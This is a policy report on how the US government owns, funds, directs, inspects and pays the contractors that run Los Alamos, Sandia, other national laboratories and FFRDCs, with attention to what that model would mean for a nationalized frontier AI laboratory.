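# Contractor-Operated National Laboratories and Federally Funded Research Centers: Their Record, and What It Means for a Nationalized AI Laboratory

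## What a contractor-operated laboratory is

A contractor-operated national laboratory is a research establishment that the United States government owns and funds but a university, company, nonprofit or joint venture runs under contract. Its staff are employees of the contractor, not civil servants. The arrangement dates from 1943, when the University of California agreed to operate a secret weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It now covers NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including the three responsible for nuclear weapons design and engineering (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia).

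This model has begun to interest people who expect or want the government to take over the development of the most capable AI systems. A nationalized laboratory staffed by civil servants would have to follow federal hiring procedures and pay scales, and AI companies pay far more than those scales allow. If a contractor ran the laboratory, the government could own the data centers and trained models and decide what they are for, while the staff stayed on a private payroll, perhaps under their current managers. The model also comes from a field with similar worries about secrecy and catastrophic accidents.

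### Who owns, employs, pays and decides

The division of property and people between government and contractor has hardly changed since World War II. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers. The university held the contract alone until 2006. A company called Los Alamos National Security then ran the laboratory until 2018, when it was replaced by Triad National Security, a joint venture of the university, the Texas A&M University System and the research nonprofit Battelle. The land, supercomputers and plutonium stayed in place, and most of the staff kept their jobs under a new employer.

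The sponsoring agency funds the laboratory, usually through cost reimbursement, in which the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and may add a fee. Operators of the Energy laboratories do not have to advance the money, since they draw on accounts that the department funds. Under a fixed-price contract, by contrast, a supplier promises a result for a stated sum and absorbs any overrun. The usual justification for cost reimbursement is that nobody can price work in advance without knowing what it will involve. Barber (2026), in *Trump order seeks shift to firm fixed-price government contracts*, reports a corporate executive making the same point about nuclear cleanup, where companies often learn the extent of the contamination only after they start.

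In an executive order of April 30, 2026, the president made fixed-price contracts the default for most federal purchasing, on the ground that reimbursing contractors' costs gives them little reason to control those costs. The order also requires each agency to review its ten largest contracts that are not fixed-price and renegotiate them where practicable. Contracts involving research and development are exempt from that review, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *New Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price Contracting*. The exemption should cover the existing laboratory contracts, though agencies must now report the cost-type contracts they approve and justify them in writing.

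Under cost reimbursement, the government also bears most losses. If an experiment fails or a building costs twice its estimate, the government ordinarily pays. The operator can lose its fee, its reputation and eventually the contract, and it must cover costs that the contract does not allow, including many fines and penalties. For the largest risk, a nuclear accident that harms the public, the government indemnifies the operator by promising to pay injured people's claims against it. DuPont insisted on protection against losses before it agreed to build and run the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. The Price-Anderson Act put nuclear indemnity into statute in 1957, up to a ceiling that Congress has since raised. A separate 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets defense-related agencies offer indemnity for other unusually hazardous work. Without indemnity there might be no operators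 to choose from, because few universities or companies would risk their own assets to run a plutonium facility for a modest fee.

The government sponsor has the final say over what the laboratory studies. It sets the missions and the budget, and the operator decides how to carry out the work, though in practice laboratory scientists propose a good deal of the research that the sponsor funds. The purchasing rules for the Energy Department's contracts, *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, bar the operator from determining basic government policy, supervising government employees (except incidentally, in training them) or exercising police powers beyond guarding the plant. They also direct contracting officers to secure "broad and continuing rights" for the government to take part in technical and managerial decisions. An operator therefore has much less independence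 than an ordinary contractor hired to deliver a finished product.

### From Los Alamos to the Atomic Energy Commission

The Army ran the wartime bomb project and at first planned to staff Los Alamos with scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was trying to recruit physicists, and several of them, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected. They thought military rank would get in the way of scientific argument. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, settled for a civilian laboratory on an Army post, which meant the civilians needed an employer.

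The University of California, where Oppenheimer taught, signed the contract in April 1943, effective from January. Its role was largely administrative. It hired and paid staff and bought supplies, while Oppenheimer answered to Groves for the technical work. Robert Underhill, the university officer who negotiated the contract, did not at first know what the laboratory was for. Other contractors on the project were more involved in the technical work. The University of Chicago ran the laboratory that built the first reactor, and DuPont designed and operated Hanford.

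Congress could have ended the arrangement after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the whole complex to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on January 1, 1947. The commission's laboratories later passed to the Department of Energy. The act required government ownership of fissionable material and of the plants that made it in quantity, but it let the commission either run those plants itself or hire contractors to run them. The commission kept the contractors, even though its first chairman, David Lilienthal, was familiar with direct operation. He had come from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built its dams with its own workforce.

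The commission's reasons for using contractors were mostly practical. Contractors already employed most of the workforce. Scientists were leaving for universities, and moving them onto civil-service terms might have driven out more. The commission also wanted the management experience of large industrial firms and the standing of leading universities, neither of which a new agency could build quickly. The argument about pay and hiring has lasted longest. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, Gallo (2026) notes a widespread belief, "then, as now," that the government's inflexibility makes it hard to recruit and keep technical talent. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees.

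None of this was a comparison of contractor operation with the alternatives. The commission inherited a working system in the middle of an arms race and had strong reasons not to disturb it.

### GOCO, GOGO, FFRDC and the management and operating contract

Four terms recur in writing about these laboratories, and writers often use them as if they were interchangeable. They answer different questions.

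At a *government-owned, contractor-operated* (GOCO) facility, the government owns the site and equipment, and an outside organization employs the staff and runs operations. Los Alamos is a GOCO laboratory, but many GOCO facilities are not laboratories. For example, the Army owns the Holston Army Ammunition Plant in Tennessee, which makes military explosives, and the arms company BAE Systems operates it.

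Government employees run a *government-owned, government-operated* (GOGO) site. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mainly on fossil fuels and related technologies, is the only GOGO laboratory among the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. *DOE Project Streamlining*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that the department manages it directly. The laboratory too buys support services from contractors.

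A *federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC) is a research center with a long-term, privileged relationship to a sponsoring agency, run by an outside organization under special procurement rules. The status does not depend on who owns the building. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, runs three FFRDCs for the Defense Department and one for Homeland Security, and its analysts work largely from RAND's offices. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Air Force and Space Force on satellites and rockets, also has its own premises.

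Official sources differ on whether the government must own an FFRDC's facilities. *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the government's statistical office for research, describes FFRDCs in general as government-owned and contractor-operated. The looser criteria that the government adopted in 1967 called for facilities that the government either owned or funded through the contract. A study center that charges its rent to the government can meet that requirement.

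A *management and operating contract* is mainly used by the Energy Department. *Subpart 17.6* defines it as an agreement to run, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled establishment for research, development, testing or special production that is devoted wholly or mainly to the agency's major programs. The work must be long-term and substantially separate from the contractor's other business. Sixteen of the laboratories in this report operate under these contracts, but so do factories. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the Savannah River Site, a nuclear materials complex in South Carolina, as having a management and operating contract without FFRDC status. The Savannah River National Laboratory, at the same location, has a different operator and is an FFRDC.

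| Establishment | Owner of the premises | Employer of the staff | Terms that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Government | Triad National Security | GOCO, FFRDC, management and operating contract |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Government | Government, with contractor support | GOGO |
| Holston Army Ammunition Plant | Government | BAE Systems | GOCO |
| Savannah River Site | Government | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions | GOCO, management and operating contract |
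| RAND's Project Air Force | RAND | RAND | FFRDC |

If a nationalized AI developer were set up as a RAND-style center, the government would get privileged advice and research, but the computers would remain privately owned. In a GOCO laboratory, the government would own the computers and presumably the models.

### The procurement rules for FFRDCs

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, has governed FFRDCs since 1990. Agencies now apply a rewritten version, which the council in charge of the regulation issued as part of its *FAR Overhaul*. The law firm Wiley's running account, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), reports that the council proposed formal rules on both FFRDCs and management and operating contracts on September 18, 2026, so details may still change.

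An FFRDC must meet a special long-term research or development need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. Before creating one, the sponsor has to check the alternatives, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and invite comments (unless a law requires the center), and notify the White House science office. It must also make sure the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. Without that expertise, the sponsor has little means of controlling the people who do the research.

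In return for filling the need, the center gets access beyond what ordinary contractors get to government and other suppliers' data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and to government employees, equipment and property. This access obliges the center to act objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

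A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. Its agreement with its sponsor must bar it from bidding against them for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It may work for other agencies when the private sector does not offer what they need. The ban on bidding does not apply to the center's parent company, so Honeywell, whose subsidiary operates Sandia, can still sell to the government through its other businesses. An FFRDC also may not do quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it. Both restrictions would matter to a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, because such companies depend on selling access to their models. A developer that became an FFRDC would probably have to give up or spin off much of that business, or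 obtain an exception from Congress.

The agreement between sponsor and center lasts at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five years at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the work, whether other sources could supply it, how efficiently the center has performed, and whether its managers control costs. The agency's head must approve the result. If the sponsor no longer wants the center, the government must phase it out unless another agency takes it over.

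The text still encourages long relationships, on the theory that continuity attracts good people, and long relationships have resulted. Gallo gives the example of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, which has worked under the same contract since 1964. *Subpart 17.6* gives another reason these relationships last: the work is so specialized that agencies often have little room to hold a competition or change operators. That also makes a five-year review less of a threat to the current operator.

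### The size of the system

NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sponsor the rest. By Gallo's count, 26 are research and development laboratories, 10 are centers for studies and analysis, and 5 do systems engineering.

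The FFRDCs together spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, and the federal government supplied 98.4 percent of it. The total barely rose from the year before, and after inflation it fell by more than 2 percent. The share of federally funded research and development that FFRDCs carried out rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024.

Spending is very uneven. NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026) puts Sandia at $4.7 billion, Los Alamos at $4.1 billion and Livermore at $2.2 billion, so the three weapons laboratories account for about a third of the total. RAND's four centers spent $236 million combined. These figures exclude capital projects, so the full cost of running the sites is higher.

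The centers reported 96,266 research and development personnel in fiscal 2025, down from 102,712 a year earlier. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because one center did not answer the 2025 survey and the statisticians estimated its figures. About 46,000 of the 2025 personnel were researchers, and the rest were technicians and support staff. The centers' work has shifted toward application, with basic research falling from 38 percent of their federally funded spending in 2007 to 21 percent in 2025.

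## How the Department of Energy directs and checks its laboratories

Under the Department of Energy's laboratory contracts, the government is supposed to decide what a laboratory works on and leave the operator to decide how. The most detailed study of how well the department follows this rule came from the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (the 2015 Commission), which Congress created in 2014. Its nine members visited all 17 laboratories, and *Volume 1* of their final report (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) distinguished direction from management. The Commission held that officials should set goals, provide money and check results, but not prescribe methods. In return, the operator has to be open about its plans and problems.

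### How money reaches a laboratory

Congress appropriates money for a purpose such as nuclear weapons work and divides it into lines for particular programs. The White House budget office then releases the money to the department, sometimes one quarter at a time. A program office at the department's headquarters splits each line into budget codes and divides those among the sites. Project managers often break a code into tasks with milestones, and the laboratory sets up its own accounts to match.

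*Volume 2* of the same report (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) traces the money for fiscal year 2014 through these stages. The weapons appropriation belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories and plants. The 70 weapons lines in the law became 321 budget codes, which became 1,278 separate controls when divided among the sites. Including money from earlier years, NNSA was managing 2,369 controls.

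| Funding | Program lines in law, 2014 | Budget codes, 2014 | Controls after division among sites, 2014 | Controls on all years' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70 | 321 | 1,278 | 2,369 |
| Office of Science | 26 | 253 | 1,054 | 2,120 |
| Defense environmental cleanup | 33 | 119 | 609 | 1,292 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 18 | 84 | 553 | 1,253 |

Each control limits how a laboratory can use its money. To shift funds between two budget codes, a laboratory has to ask headquarters, which checks that the change stays within congressional limits and records it in the accounts. Between the lines that Congress controls, NNSA could move up to $5 million or 10 percent of the line, whichever was lower, on its own authority. Anything larger needed congressional approval, which NNSA said took three to six months. At a frontier AI developer, where one training run can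 cost many times $5 million, a similar ceiling would mean that ordinary changes of plan needed congressional approval.

Late budgets make the problem worse. When Congress does not pass appropriations on time, it usually extends funding through a temporary law called a continuing resolution. The department used to manage money under these laws in fairly broad categories. Congress required narrower categories in the fiscal 2012 appropriations law and again from 2014. Department staff described one case in which 30 categories became more than 300. The Commission asked Congress to repeal the requirement.

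But the number of controls is an imperfect measure of micromanagement. The Office of Science, which oversees ten mainly civilian laboratories, had nearly as many as the weapons program, yet several laboratories said it left them some room within each project. Staff at some laboratories did not consider the fragmentation of funding a problem. How tightly a laboratory is controlled depends heavily on how project managers use the budget codes. In the program to extend the life of the B61 nuclear bomb, a single congressional budget line became four budget codes and then almost 650 increments of funding.

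NASA divided its International Space Station budget less finely. Its headquarters generally distributed the money according to a plan from the program office at Johnson Space Center, and gave managers of major projects authority over an agreed budget. Civil servants run Johnson, so the difference seems to come from how the two agencies budget, not from whether a contractor operates the site. The comparison is rough because the B61 program combined research with production at several sites and depended on other budget lines that the count leaves out.

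The department can loosen some of these controls without Congress. In 2014 its renewable energy office told its managers to double the size of funding increments and halve their number, and to set no more than one milestone per quarter for each project. The office still required a decision every 12 to 18 months on whether a project should continue.

Directors also have some research money of their own, called laboratory directed research and development. The operator raises it through a charge on other research at the site. This charge was capped at 6 percent at the time of the Commission's report. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California spent $484,000 of this money on early work that helped it and its partners win a $250 million bioenergy institute and a $500 million contract from BP. The department still approved each project, but laboratories and headquarters both told the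 Commission that this was not much of a burden.

### How instructions reach a laboratory

The department issues most of its standing instructions as directives, which cover matters from nuclear safety to personnel. An office at headquarters drafts an order, laboratories and field staff comment on it through a website, and a board of senior officials reviews it before the deputy secretary approves it. The process was supposed to take about 150 days. A contracting officer then negotiates with the operator over adding the order to the laboratory's contract. The order binds the operator only once it is in the contract.

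The laboratories had little influence over the early stages of an order. Their one representative on the review board had no vote. Their specialists usually estimated what an order would cost only after the department had approved it, when it was hard to change. Sandia's staff, for example, spent about 150 hours reviewing a proposal to replace one personnel order with two contract clauses. NNSA and the laboratory eventually left the contract as it was.

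In 2015, 87 of the department's 129 orders placed requirements on contractors. The number of directives in a laboratory's contract ranged from 41 at SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, to 97 at Los Alamos. Laboratories that did more dangerous work generally had more directives, but Brookhaven, a civilian laboratory in New York State, had 85, as many as Sandia. Department policy called for a review of each order every four years, but officials had not recertified 60 of the 87 in that time, and some dated from 1992.

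Some requirements were trivial, such as a contract clause on whether vending machines could accept and dispense dollar coins. Others could work against their purpose. The department's worker safety rule required the 2005 edition of the national electrical code, although the publisher had since revised the code three times. A construction crew that followed the current code, as it had been trained to do, could therefore put the operator in technical breach of its contract.

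The department is both the laboratories' customer and, for much of their work, their safety regulator. After an accident or security failure at one laboratory, officials often imposed new requirements on all of them. The Commission found that the growth in safety requirements from the early 2000s had not significantly reduced safety incidents. But it only compared trends, so it could not tell how many accidents would have happened without the new rules.

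Complaints about bureaucracy did not always match the data. In 2012 the White House budget office restricted conference spending across the government, and the department began requiring the deputy secretary's approval when its travel costs for a conference exceeded $100,000. Staff at every laboratory told the Commission that the rules discouraged scientists from attending conferences. Among the few laboratories that supplied figures, attendance between 2009 and 2014 fell from 900 to 567 at Savannah River but rose from 1,969 to 3,541 at Argonne, near Chicago. These figures do not isolate the effect of the rules, because budgets also changed over the period and nobody counted the scientists who decided not to apply.

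The Commission recommended letting laboratories follow ordinary federal, state and national standards instead of the department's own for work that was not nuclear, highly hazardous or classified. A nationalized AI developer might not benefit much from that exemption. If the government took over a developer because its models were dangerous, it would probably classify much of the research and treat the rest as hazardous.

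### Who checks the work

The department keeps a team of federal officials at the laboratory, called a *site office* (NNSA calls it a field office), to administer the contract, approve certain agreements with outside partners and check the operator's performance. Support centers elsewhere supply lawyers, procurement staff and other specialists. Some could also veto decisions, and the Commission wanted that power moved to the site offices or headquarters. Laboratory staff had a saying that almost anyone in the approval chain could refuse a request but only the person at the top could approve it.

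Further checks come from outside the site. The department's inspector general looks for waste and fraud, and its Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects safety and security. The GAO audits the laboratories. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, examines safety at nuclear weapons sites. The following table gives the number of external assessments of laboratory operations in fiscal 2014, including those by site offices, and the number of site-office staff around that time.

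| Laboratory | Sponsor or overseeing office | External assessments | Site-office staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Office of Science | 12 | 3 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Office of Science | 27 | 9 |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | 69 or 71 | 27 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | 116 | 86 |
| Sandia | NNSA | 120 | 81 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | 324 | 83 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | NASA | 23 | 31 |
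| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Air Force | 72 | 0 to 2 |
| The Aerospace Corporation | Air Force | 3 | 0 |

Livermore had almost three times as many inspections as Los Alamos. The weapons laboratories would be expected to have more inspections than others because they are large and handle nuclear materials, but that does not explain the difference between these two. Livermore's site office alone conducted about 200 inspections and made more than 1,000 brief walkthroughs. Other agencies' laboratories generally had fewer inspections, but Lincoln Laboratory, which develops military electronics, had more relative to its budget than Sandia did.

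The number of assessments a laboratory undergoes is a poor guide to how much work they take. Brookhaven's staff did not find their site office's many checks burdensome. Idaho National Laboratory had only 37 external assessments, but one was a security inspection that lasted three months instead of the planned three weeks. It involved 15,000 printed pages and two full-scale mock attacks, and it cost the laboratory $1.3 million. According to Glauthier and colleagues, the laboratory had already identified every problem that the inspectors reported. The inspection still had some value, because without checking, the department could not have known that the laboratory's own list was complete. Most laboratories did not record the hours they spent on assessments, so the Commission could not estimate the total cost.

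The government could reduce this duplication by making more use of the operator's own checks. Each laboratory has a *contractor assurance system*, which consists of internal audits, performance measures and procedures for correcting problems. If federal officials can see the results and have reason to trust them, they can concentrate on the riskiest work. In 2010, the Office of Science began having experts from other laboratories review these systems, and some site offices cut their staff by half as they came to rely on the systems.

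Argonne's radiation protection program, for example, had repeatedly broken federal rules under the older style of inspection. The site office then worked with the laboratory and its operator, the University of Chicago, to correct the problems, and officials used the assurance system to see whether the changes were working. The program eventually came into compliance. The people involved credited the system, but the operator and site office had also become more active, and either change might have been enough.

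At the weapons laboratories, the assurance systems mostly added work. NNSA officials checked whether each system was rigorous enough, but they seldom reduced their own inspections when it performed well. In 2015 the GAO found that NNSA had no settled policy on how to use information from the systems. NNSA doubted that the systems were reliable enough to replace federal inspections.

### What the reviews of 2013 to 2015 found

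Three reviews in quick succession came to similar conclusions. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, reported in 2013 that thousands of small budget categories were raising administrative costs and hindering the laboratories' missions. It compared the department's laboratories with research centers sponsored by other agencies and found that the main difference in oversight was the site offices' inspections, which came on top of outside audits. It recommended that site offices coordinate these audits and requests for information, and that the department further develop its assurance systems.

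In 2014 a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, examined the governance of the nuclear weapons program. The panel concluded that NNSA's checks on individual transactions were expensive and counterproductive. It also criticized the fee structure and the large field offices, and said the department did too little to develop its staff's technical and managerial skills. It wanted Congress and the department to reduce the number of budget controls.

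The 2015 Commission (Glauthier and colleagues) reviewed the whole laboratory system and blamed both the department and the laboratories for a breakdown of trust. Laboratories concealed some of their contacts with Congress and other agencies, told the department about problems late, and quietly started programs to claim new fields of research. Officials responded by imposing more milestones, budget limits and approvals. The Commission described a cycle in which secrecy led to micromanagement, which gave the laboratories less reason to be open. It recommended that each laboratory agree on a short annual operating plan with the department. A laboratory that kept to its plan and reported openly would get more freedom, while one that performed badly would face closer control. The Commission also recommended paying operators fixed fees.

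The Office of Science had better relations with its laboratories than NNSA had with its own. Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven had much better relations with their site offices than a decade earlier. The Commission attributed part of the difference to the Office of Science's sense of responsibility for its laboratories' long-term health. The office also had one official who screened information requests to all ten of its laboratories, whereas Livermore, an NNSA laboratory, recorded more than 155 requests in one year. But most of the Office of Science's work is unclassified and less dangerous than NNSA's, and its laboratories can be compared with one another. NNSA could screen requests in the same way more easily than it could relax its control over plutonium.

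The three reviews were not entirely independent. Augustine also served on the 2015 Commission, while a Lockheed Martin subsidiary was running Sandia. Two other commissioners, Wanda Austin and Charles Elachi, headed the Aerospace Corporation and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, both of which the Commission used for comparison. Their experience was relevant, but it may have made them more sympathetic to operators than to federal overseers. The department and the laboratories supplied the figures on budgets and assessments, so those figures do not depend on the commissioners' sympathies.

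Much of the advice had been given before. The Commission counted more than 50 reviews of the laboratories over the previous four decades, many with the same criticisms and recommendations. It found that none had produced comprehensive change, and it proposed a standing body to track whether its own 36 recommendations were carried out.

### The response in 2016

The department responded in February 2016. It and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the findings (Ambrose, 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). In a foreword quoted in *DOE Responds to National Labs Report* (Conover, 2016), Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz called resetting the relationship with the laboratories one of his priorities. Moniz had already revived a council of laboratory directors and involved the laboratories more in planning. The department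 had also set up two working groups on leaner contracts, and one was considering replacing the usual contract with a cooperative agreement, a looser form of federal funding.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise the secretary, endorsed the Commission's report but criticized its reasoning. The board's *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016) objected that the Commission had not compared the existing structure with very different ways of organizing the laboratories. The Commission had concluded, in effect, that the laboratories were doing their job and that overregulation was holding them back, and the board thought such a comparison would have made this more convincing. The objection matters for anyone who cites the Commission in favor of a contractor-operated AI laboratory, because the Commission showed how the department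 had departed from its own model but did not test whether civil servants, a government corporation or a regulated private company would do better.

The board also noted that the recommendations had no timetable, and warned that bureaucratic interests greatly delay even good proposals unless the secretary is directly involved. It suggested that three of the department's under secretaries form the standing body to track progress, whereas the Commission had wanted a credible independent group, perhaps at the National Academies. The under secretaries would have had more power to enforce deadlines, but the department would have been judging its own progress.

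### What the department has carried out

In a follow-up letter to Moniz, Glauthier (2016), who had co-chaired the Commission, said he was pleased with the progress after one year. However, he had a stake in the recommendations, and he was writing only nine months after the department's formal response.

The Department of Energy's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016) extended contractor assurance beyond safety, security, health and the environment to business and financial systems, and directed officials to use the results where appropriate. But the department did not define what makes an assurance system effective, according to a later review described in Executive Gov, a trade publication. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had pointed out the same gap in 2022.

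The review looked at the department's nuclear cleanup office and contractors at three sites. Federal officials rated the system at Hanford effective, even though a review there found that the contractor had improperly closed or poorly documented nearly 40 percent of a sample of high-priority problems. They also rated Idaho's system effective, although its contractor reported 15 radiological events in eight months that put workers at risk of overexposure. These contractors did cleanup work and did not run laboratories, but the same problem would arise at a laboratory, because relying on an operator's own checks saves effort only if the government can tell when those checks are failing.

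Recent changes have given the laboratories more authority. Energy Secretary Chris Wright raised the cost limit on construction projects whose approval the department can delegate to $300 million, up from $50 million, according to Executive Gov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs*. The same revision limited independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion, according to the GAO. In August 2025 the department's nuclear energy office replaced the general order on oversight with its own version for the sites it covers.

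A broader rewrite followed in August 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced updated directives for laboratories, plants and other sites, intended to remove outdated and duplicative requirements while keeping strong safety and security standards. It cited more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, the GAO and others. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in the lab's contract.

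In two of its new orders, the Department of Energy has loosened some rules for its laboratories but kept its independent inspections. *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026) gives laboratory directors "broad flexibility" in running their discretionary research programs. *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) keeps the Office of Enterprise Assessments as a separate inspectorate with no responsibility for managing the laboratories or making policy.

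When the department cancels a directive, any of its requirements already in an operator's contract stay in force until the two sides change the contract. The contract list for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, shows new versions of the orders on emergency management and independent oversight dated August 18, 2026, five days after the announcement, and the removal of another order the same day. Berkeley expected to spend the following weeks and months revising its internal policies, procedures and training to match the new directives. Moving money between the lines in an appropriations law still requires Congress, even under the new directives.

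## How operators are paid and graded

The government repays a laboratory's allowable costs even when research fails, so it rewards or punishes the operator financially mainly through the fee it pays on top of those costs. It sets a *fixed fee* in advance and pays it regardless of the yearly grade, but it decides an *award fee* each year by judging the operator's performance. Some contracts also let the operator earn extra contract years, called an *award term*, by performing well. Fees go to the operator, so a high grade does not add to the laboratory's research budget.

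### The yearly cycle

Each October, at the start of the fiscal year, the department issues a performance evaluation plan for each laboratory. The plan lists broad goals, several objectives under each goal, and a few specific results that officials want that year. Livermore's plan for fiscal 2026, for example, called for the conceptual design of a new building by the end of September. Officials can change a plan partway through the year. The Department of Energy's *Contractor Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, records that in January 2025 officials deleted an objective on diversity and accessibility and reassigned its weight.

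During the year, officials gather evidence from inspections, audits, program reviews and the operator's own assurance system. NNSA gives its operators feedback twice a year. After the year ends, the operator submits a self-assessment and can ask to meet the federal official who sets the fee. NNSA combines assessments from the field office and headquarters programs into a rating for each goal and for the contract as a whole. The fee official then decides the amount, without needing the operator's agreement.

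At the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the organizations that pay for research at a laboratory grade its scientific work, and each organization's grade counts in proportion to its spending. The site office grades safety, business systems, buildings and security, and headquarters leaders grade the operator's leadership. The Office of Science says the graders then meet to compare proposed scores across all ten laboratories. The meetings are meant to make grading consistent, but they may also discourage unusually high or low scores.

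The grades also help determine how long an operator keeps its contract. Fermilab's current contract, for example, runs five years, to the end of 2029, and has an award-term clause under which the department can extend it. The Office of Science also consults past grades when deciding whether to extend an expiring contract or hold a competition.

### How the Office of Science turns scores into fees

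The Office of Science scores each operator on eight goals from 0 to 4.3, much like an American grade-point average. A score of 3.1 to 3.4 is a B+, which means the operator met expectations. Fermilab's *Modification No. 006* (2025), a contract amendment, contains the full rules. If the operator misses one of the results specified for the year, the related objective must score below a B+.

Officials first combine the three science goals, with program management counting for 25 percent. They divide the other 75 percent between research results and the construction and operation of research facilities according to spending, with at least 30 percent for research results. They then calculate a separate operations score, weighting safety at 30 percent, business systems at 30 percent, buildings at 25 percent and security at 15 percent. The leadership grade makes up a quarter of each final score.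 The science score determines what share of the fee the operator can earn, and the operations score determines a multiplier.

| Final score | Share of fee earned for science | Multiplier for operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1–4.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.8–4.0 | 97% | 100% |
| 3.5–3.7 | 94% | 100% |
| 3.1–3.4 | 91% | 100% |
| 2.8–3.0 | 88% | 95% |
| 2.5–2.7 | 85% | 90% |
| 2.1–2.4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1.8–2.0 | 50% | 75% |
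| 1.1–1.7 | 0% | 60% |
| 0–1.0 | 0% | 0% |

For example, the DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* shows an A for research results, a B+ for both leadership and safety, and an A- for everything else. The card gives only letters, so suppose the A was a 3.9, each A- a 3.6 and each B+ a 3.3. Suppose also that research results counted for 45 percent of the science score and facilities for 30 percent.

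- Science goals: (0.45 × 3.9) + (0.30 × 3.6) + (0.25 × 3.6) = 3.735
- Science score with leadership: (0.75 × 3.735) + (0.25 × 3.3) = 3.63, which rounds to 3.6 and earns 94 percent
- Operations goals: (0.30 × 3.3) + (0.70 × 3.6) = 3.51
- Operations score with leadership: (0.75 × 3.51) + (0.25 × 3.3) = 3.46, which rounds to 3.5 and gives a multiplier of 100 percent
- Fee: 94 percent × 100 percent = 94 percent

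WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) reported that Argonne's operator earned $6 million, or 94 percent of the available fee, which implies a maximum of about $6.4 million. A drop in its science score to a B+ would have reduced the fee it earned by only about $190,000.

The operations grade can reduce the fee but not raise it. The scale is generous to an operator that only meets expectations, since a B+ earns 91 percent of the available fee. Federal purchasing rules use five ratings, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Excellent." A contractor that has only met its requirements is "Satisfactory" and can earn no more than 50 percent, while an "Excellent" one has exceeded almost all of the significant criteria. The Office of Science counts any science score of 3.1 or more as "Excellent." It defends this by saying that it deliberately set its expectations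 for a B+ very high.

### How NNSA turns ratings into fees

NNSA uses the federal ratings directly. "Excellent" earns 91 to 100 percent of the award fee, "Very Good" 76 to 90 percent, "Good" 51 to 75 percent, "Satisfactory" up to 50 percent, and "Unsatisfactory" nothing. Officials have no formula for turning evidence into a rating. They weigh accomplishments against problems and can allow for difficulties outside the operator's control.

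The following table uses the ratings and percentages in NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which covers Los Alamos in fiscal 2025. Multiplying each goal's available fee by its percentage gives the amount earned.

| Goal | Award fee available | Rating | Share earned | Amount earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $10.0 million | Very Good | 90% | $9.0 million |
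| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | Excellent | 93% | $2.6 million |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | Excellent | 98% | $2.8 million |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.3 million | Very Good | 85% | $3.6 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.3 million | Good | 75% | $3.2 million |
| Leadership | $4.3 million | Excellent | 93% | $4.0 million |
| Total | $28.5 million | Very Good | 89% | $25.2 million |

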